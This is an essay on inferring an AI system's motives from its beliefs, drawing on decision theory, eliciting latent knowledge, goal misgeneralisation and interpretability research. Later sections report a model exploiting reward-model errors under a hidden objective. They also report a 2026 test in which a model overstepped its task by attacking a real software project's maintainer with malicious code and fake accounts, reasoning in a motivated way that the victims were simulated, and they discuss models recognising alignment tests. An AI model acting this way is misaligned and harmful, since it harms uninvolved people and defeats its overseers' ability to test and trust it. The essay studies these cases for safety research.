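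The supposition that an agent's beliefs are known makes less sense to a strict behaviourist, for whom credences also summarise choices. The observers who thought in dollars and in yen attributed different credences to the same agent but agreed about everything it would choose. On this view neither was wrong, so fixing the credences is only picking a convention. We then learn nothing about the agent from the supposition unless the options are described partly by their odds, as lotteries are.

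Even a mentalist has to say which features of the credences are real. *Realism and representations in decision theory* describes ways to change an agent's probabilities without changing its preferences, as long as the utilities, or the rule for combining them with the probabilities, change to match. One can multiply every probability by ten, which seems to change only the notation, or one can bend the probabilities along a wavy curve. The second change seems to describe somebody who is more confident about some things and less confident about others than the original agent, and who weighs that confidence differently.

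Interpretivists attribute beliefs and desires together, but they can still take the beliefs as given when asking about desires. Lewis compares several procedures for interpreting a person. One, which he bases on Davidson's work, relies on which sentences a speaker accepts as true, the evidence that *A New Approach to Charity* quotes Davidson as choosing. It settles the beliefs first and then finds desires that make sense of the person's behaviour. Lewis objects that this ignores what behaviour other than speech shows about beliefs, and he prefers to settle beliefs and desires in one step. But he also says that the order is a side issue, because what matters is which complete interpretations satisfy all the principles. One can therefore coherently ask how many different sets of desires would complete an interpretation whose beliefs are already correct.

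When an agent's beliefs are known, interpreters can't explain a puzzling choice by revising their estimate of those beliefs, as they normally could. The walker who took an umbrella at credences of 0.1 and 0.8, but not at 0.4, had to be either indifferent or very peculiar. If we had only estimated those credences, the simpler and more charitable explanation would be that we were wrong about how likely the walker thought rain was on Tuesday.

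## What would knowing an AI system's credences tell us about its motives?

We can know most agents' exact credences only in a thought experiment. AI systems are the most likely exception. Their developers can inspect every number inside them and rerun the same decision thousands of times, and researchers are looking for ways to make systems report what they believe. But even if a system's reports were perfectly accurate, we might not know the system's motives.

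### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose an AI system guards a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show under various plans. A plan may lead to reassuring pictures because the vault is safe or because somebody has tampered with the cameras. The system may know which, but a person who sees only the pictures doesn't. The problem is to train the system to report what it believes, even about things its developers can't check.

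Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal version. In their example, a system sees measurements of temperature, rain and wind, and must answer whether the sun was shining. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the one the system considers most likely given the measurements. If elicitation fully succeeded, we would get honest answers to any question the system could understand, such as whether a new drug is poisonous or a program contains a hidden fault. People could then reject dangerous plans without knowing anything about the system's motives.

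But we can't infer a system's aims from its reported beliefs alone. An honest system might tell us that a software repair has a 60 percent chance of working and a 95 percent chance of pleasing the customer, and we still wouldn't know which of the two it cares about.

Getting honest reports also depends on the system's motives. Friedl and colleagues consider a system that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether programs are correct. It could learn to report whether a program is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. If the engineer labels every training example correctly, both give the same answers in training, but they differ on programs whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may then produce the system that predicts the engineer, if the training method does not favor any system over others that do equally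 well on the training examples. If the engineer's training labels contain mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system will predict the engineer.

Aiming to report one's beliefs and aiming to give answers that people would mark as correct are also observationally equivalent. Developers therefore can't learn a system's credences by asking unless they already know that it aims to report its beliefs. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that use information about the system's internals as well as its answers. For now, suppose that some method gives us all of the system's credences.

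### Choosing what it believes is worse

A company uses an AI system to repair faults in its software. The manager wants repairs that work, and approves or rejects each one. For one fault, the system can make a thorough repair, which it thinks has a 90 percent chance of working, or a quick one, which it thinks has a 60 percent chance.

Suppose that a helpful system gains a utility of 1 if the repair works, and an approval-seeking system gains 1 if the manager approves it. The manager tests each repair for a month, and both systems are certain that the manager will approve it if it works and reject it otherwise. The thorough repair then has an expected utility of 0.9 for both systems and the quick one 0.6, so both choose the thorough repair. They will continue to make the same choices as long as they believe that the manager will approve a repair if and only if it works. Knowing these credences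 doesn't help us tell the systems apart, but it explains why we can't do so from their choices.

Now suppose that the manager only glances at the repairs, and that both systems have these credences:

| | Repair works | Manager approves |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough repair | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Quick repair | 0.6 | 0.95 |

The helpful system still chooses the thorough repair, but the approval-seeking one switches to the quick repair. If a system makes the quick repair, it has chosen an act that, given its credences, it expects to be worse for the manager. Assuming it maximises expected utility, its utility function differs from the manager's.

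Choosing the thorough repair doesn't prove the opposite. A system might give weight $w$ to whether the repair works and $1-w$ to approval. It chooses the thorough repair if $w$ is above

$$w^* = \frac{\Delta_{\text{approval}}}{\Delta_{\text{approval}} + \Delta_{\text{benefit}}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{approval}}$ is how much more likely the manager is to approve the quick repair, and $\Delta_{\text{benefit}}$ is how much more likely the thorough one is to work. Here these are 0.25 and 0.3, so the threshold is about 0.45. A system that cares about approval almost as much as about the manager's interests would pass.

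A more tempting case gives a stricter test. If the thorough repair is 5 percentage points more likely to work but 85 points less likely to win approval, the threshold rises to 0.94. The threshold stays below 1 as long as the thorough repair is more likely to work, so a system can pass any such test if it gives approval a small enough weight. The system might also care about something that none of the tests varied, such as how much computing power it will have next year. Good choices in a limited set of situations therefore cannot confirm that a system shares its principal's utility function, however many it makes, although a single choice can refute it.

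The refutation assumes that we are right about the manager's preferences and that the system maximises exactly. If choices instead follow a softmax with a temperature of 0.1, the helpful system will make the quick repair by mistake about 5 percent of the time, and the approval-seeking system will make it about 92 percent of the time. One quick repair is then only evidence of a difference, and we would need to see how often the system makes them.

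Knowing the credences also makes good behaviour more informative. A system that suspects the manager of secretly testing everything has a reason to make thorough repairs, whatever its motives. An observer who knew its credences could ignore the repairs it made under that suspicion and look at those it made when it was confident that nobody would check.

### What the system believes about itself

The strongest reply to this is that a system's credences would include beliefs about its own aims and about what it would do in situations nobody has observed, as well as beliefs about repairs and managers. If we know all of its credences, we know what it thinks it wants.

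Knowing an AI system's credences could add a great deal to what its choices tell us about its motives. Suppose we have only watched the system under a manager who tests everything, and we learn that its credence is 0.97 that it would make the quick repair for a manager who only glanced. If it is right about itself, we have learned the result of an experiment without running it. We could do the same for every situation it can imagine, which would remove much of the experimental ambiguity that made observers look for second environments. Bellot and colleagues showed that behaviour in familiar situations doesn't determine what an agent expects in unfamiliar ones, but complete credences would include those expectations.

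If two utility functions agree about every possible choice, an AI system's accurate beliefs about its hypothetical choices can't tell us which one it has, but its beliefs about its own aims might. Mr Smith, for example, knows whether he wants his wife to live, even if nothing he could do would affect whether she does. A mentalist would accept that a true belief of this kind settles which utility function the agent has, whereas a behaviourist would doubt that there is any fact beyond what the agent would choose for the belief to be about.

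The reply fails if the system has no opinion about its aims, or is wrong about them. We supposed that we know its credences exactly, but the credences themselves may still be wrong. Developers train language models to describe themselves as helpful, so a model might sincerely believe that it is helpful even if its other training has led it to pursue something else.

Suppose 99 percent of helpful systems and 80 percent of approval-seeking systems believe they are helpful, and the rest believe they are approval-seeking. Finding that a system believes it is helpful multiplies the odds that it is helpful by only 0.99/0.8, or about 1.24. Finding that a system believes it is approval-seeking multiplies the odds that it is approval-seeking by 0.2/0.01, or 20. As with choices, evidence of approval-seeking would be much more informative than evidence of helpfulness.

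*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show language models observing their own internal states. In one, models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did about as well, so the models may have been using the text too. In the other, models had to detect whether researchers had directly altered their internal activity. Four open-weight models often reported an alteration when the researchers had only changed the prompt, which suggests that they were noticing something unusual rather than the alteration itself.

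That is evidence against a special power of introspection, but the reply requires only that the system's beliefs be true, however it came by them. Singh and colleagues also describe more encouraging results. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a problem, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than another model with the same information. Plunkett and colleagues could check the reports because they had set only a few weights. Nobody can yet do the same for a model's beliefs about whatever broad aims it acquired during ordinary training.

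### Aims that training leaves open

The repair example has a well-known counterpart in machine learning. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still played competently, but it had learned to reach the end of the level rather than get the coin. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

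Friedl and colleagues have since shown that this can happen whenever two very different goals have the same best policies throughout training. If the training method could produce any agent that does well in training, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. Making the agent more capable doesn't solve this, because it also makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

Marks and colleagues showed in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) that a language model can acquire a strange aim. Many developers train models with a *reward model*, a program that scores answers in place of a person. Marks and colleagues taught a language model about various errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit errors it had only read about. Four teams who didn't know about this training then examined the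 model, and three discovered its hidden objective. The team that failed had no access to the model's internals or its training data.

Knowing the model's credences would have made this audit much easier. Its odd habits had little in common except that the model believed reward models would score them highly. An observer with a full list of its beliefs could have found that connection and tested it by changing a belief to see whether the habit changed too. Credences can therefore help an observer infer the shared aim of otherwise unrelated choices.

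### Utilities fitted to answers

Other researchers have tried to measure the utility functions of ordinary language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked which one the model would prefer. They then fitted an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ to each outcome. To predict how often a model will choose $x$ over $y$, we divide the gap between the averages by their combined spread,

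$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}},$$

and look up the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the two variances add up to 1 and the model chooses $x$ 84 percent of the time, for example, $x$ has an average utility 1 higher than $y$. As with softmax, the noise in the answers reveals the spacing between outcomes as well as their order.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. The largest models had circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

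One objection is that a model's answers depend on how the questions are asked. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who found that measures of a model's cultural values change with the format and phrasing of the questions. It also cites Shu and colleagues, who found that reversing the order of the options makes answers less consistent. Mazeika and colleagues deal with order by asking each question in both orders and combining the answers. A model that always picks the first option then looks indifferent between the outcomes, although it is choosing by position.

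Mazeika and colleagues also do not measure the model's beliefs. They ask it to choose between the states of the world that two descriptions imply, so the fitted utility reflects both what the model thinks would follow from an outcome and how much it values those results. A model that prefers a rescue in one country to a rescue in another may value the lives differently, or may expect the survivors to fare differently. An observer who knew its credences could separate these explanations.

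It is also unclear whether the fitted utilities affect behavior outside the questionnaire. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven language models, and the utilities correctly predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. A panel of other language models compared the work without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

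Models did almost no better work when promised an outcome they ranked highly than when promised one they ranked low. Work done for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2 percent of comparisons, and the advantage was not reliable for any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The models were capable of better work, since adding a direct request for effort improved it in 25 of the 28 combinations.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in a questionnaire aren't evidence of motivation elsewhere. That is right as a warning, but their experiment can't distinguish a model that doesn't care about the outcome from one that doesn't believe the sponsor's promise. Suppose extra effort would raise the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and the model has a credence of $p$ that the promise is real. The effort is then worth $0.2p$ times the utility of the outcome. If $p$ is close to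 zero, the model has hardly any reason to try harder, even for a rescue it values highly. Offers to fund something harmful did lead to worse work, which won only 40.5 percent of comparisons against work with no sponsor. So the models didn't ignore the promises altogether, though training to avoid harmful requests could have caused the worse work whatever they believed about the sponsor.

Inverse reinforcement learning on language models has similar limits. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz and colleagues (2024) applied it to models trained to avoid toxic text. Their best inferred reward function agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, but they found that the data didn't determine a single reward function.

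The earlier results apply to a model writing text if we treat the text so far as the state and the next word as the action. The action adds the word to the text, so the next state is certain. If the model chooses by softmax with a temperature of 1, and gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, the first answer's total reward must be $\log 9$, or about 2.2, higher. But Yamin and colleagues note that training often makes a model balance reward against staying close to a default policy. If the default already gave the two answers 90 and 10 percent of the time, the same behaviour implies no difference in reward. Even with a correct ranking of texts, we wouldn't know whether the model values an answer for its effect on the reader or for the approval it brings.

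### An attack on a real project

The asymmetry between refuting and confirming mattered in an incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network, and the model had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code (AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). AISI found no real-world harm.

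Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. If it really believed they were, the attack doesn't show that it was willing to harm anyone. If it knew that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, its utility function was not the one its developers wanted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to find out which it was. During long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was real. Then they either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it questions about the situation.

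After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits, so facts about harm changed its answers but not its choices. An explicit prohibition, added in a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", usually did change its choices, although it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

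If the answers expressed the beliefs that Mythos 5 acted on, it knowingly chose to harm someone. But it may have believed something else while it was working. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred this from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files too. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all of which favoured that conclusion. Less capable Anthropic models gave such reasons less often, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the most likely motive was to complete the task.

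In its review of other incidents, Anthropic similarly distinguishes biased reasoning about whether the internet was real from recklessness in pursuit of a task. If we knew the system's exact credences, we could tell how much each contributed to the attack. But the credences could mislead an observer who took them at face value. If a system had persuaded itself that its victims were simulated, the attack would be rational given its credences and a harmless utility function. To detect this bias, the observer would have to compare the credences with the evidence the system had, and notice that its errors always made it easier to continue.

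Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the run with Mythos 5 and three other models, starting each from the same point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for the others. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, recording how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and what reason it usually gave when it didn't.

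| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
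| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have behaved equally well, but GPT-5.5 refrained from attacking mostly because it expected an attack to fail. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if attacking were easier.

The record of Opus 5.5 isn't conclusive either. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of samples, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models have better aims or are better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of samples it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It may therefore not have thought that anybody would be harmed, though it was still breaking the rules of its task. If we knew each model's credences, we could compare the models fairly by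 looking only at cases where each was confident that the people and the consequences were real.

### Reading goals from inside a model

An observer who can look inside a model might be able to find its goals directly. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a language model multi-step programming tasks and looked for a representation of the next step before the model began it. They found this representation in 122 of the model's *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier text to later text. From the output of these heads, they could correctly describe the next step more than 90 percent of the time, three words or symbols before the model started on it. When they copied the output into a task in another programming language, the model usually carried out the same step there, with different code.

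This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the representation changed what the model did. But the representation is of a step, not the reason for taking it. A helpful system and an approval-seeking one might both be about to check a list for palindromes. The steps also came from the prompt, and Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the model kept rereading them as it worked. An aim from training wouldn't be in the prompt, so the model might represent it differently.

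The method worked less well on other kinds of task. When the model had to infer a rule from examples, the method recovered the rule from the same heads only 36 percent of the time on average. Sen Sharma and colleagues also tried the method on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. When somebody who was tired of their husband asked for help, the model seemed to be preparing to recommend drastic action before it had written a word. They offer this only as an example and don't measure how often it happens.

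*PRISM* (2026) describes a separate program that reads a model's internal activity and lists the instructions, prohibitions and sub-goals the model is currently following. Earlier methods often missed most of the instructions or reported some that weren't there. To measure such errors, researchers need to know the right answer already, as they do when they wrote the instructions themselves. They could also test these methods on models they had deliberately trained to have a particular aim, as Marks and colleagues did. For an aim that a model picked up by accident, they would have to check the reading against the model's choices, which may fit several aims.
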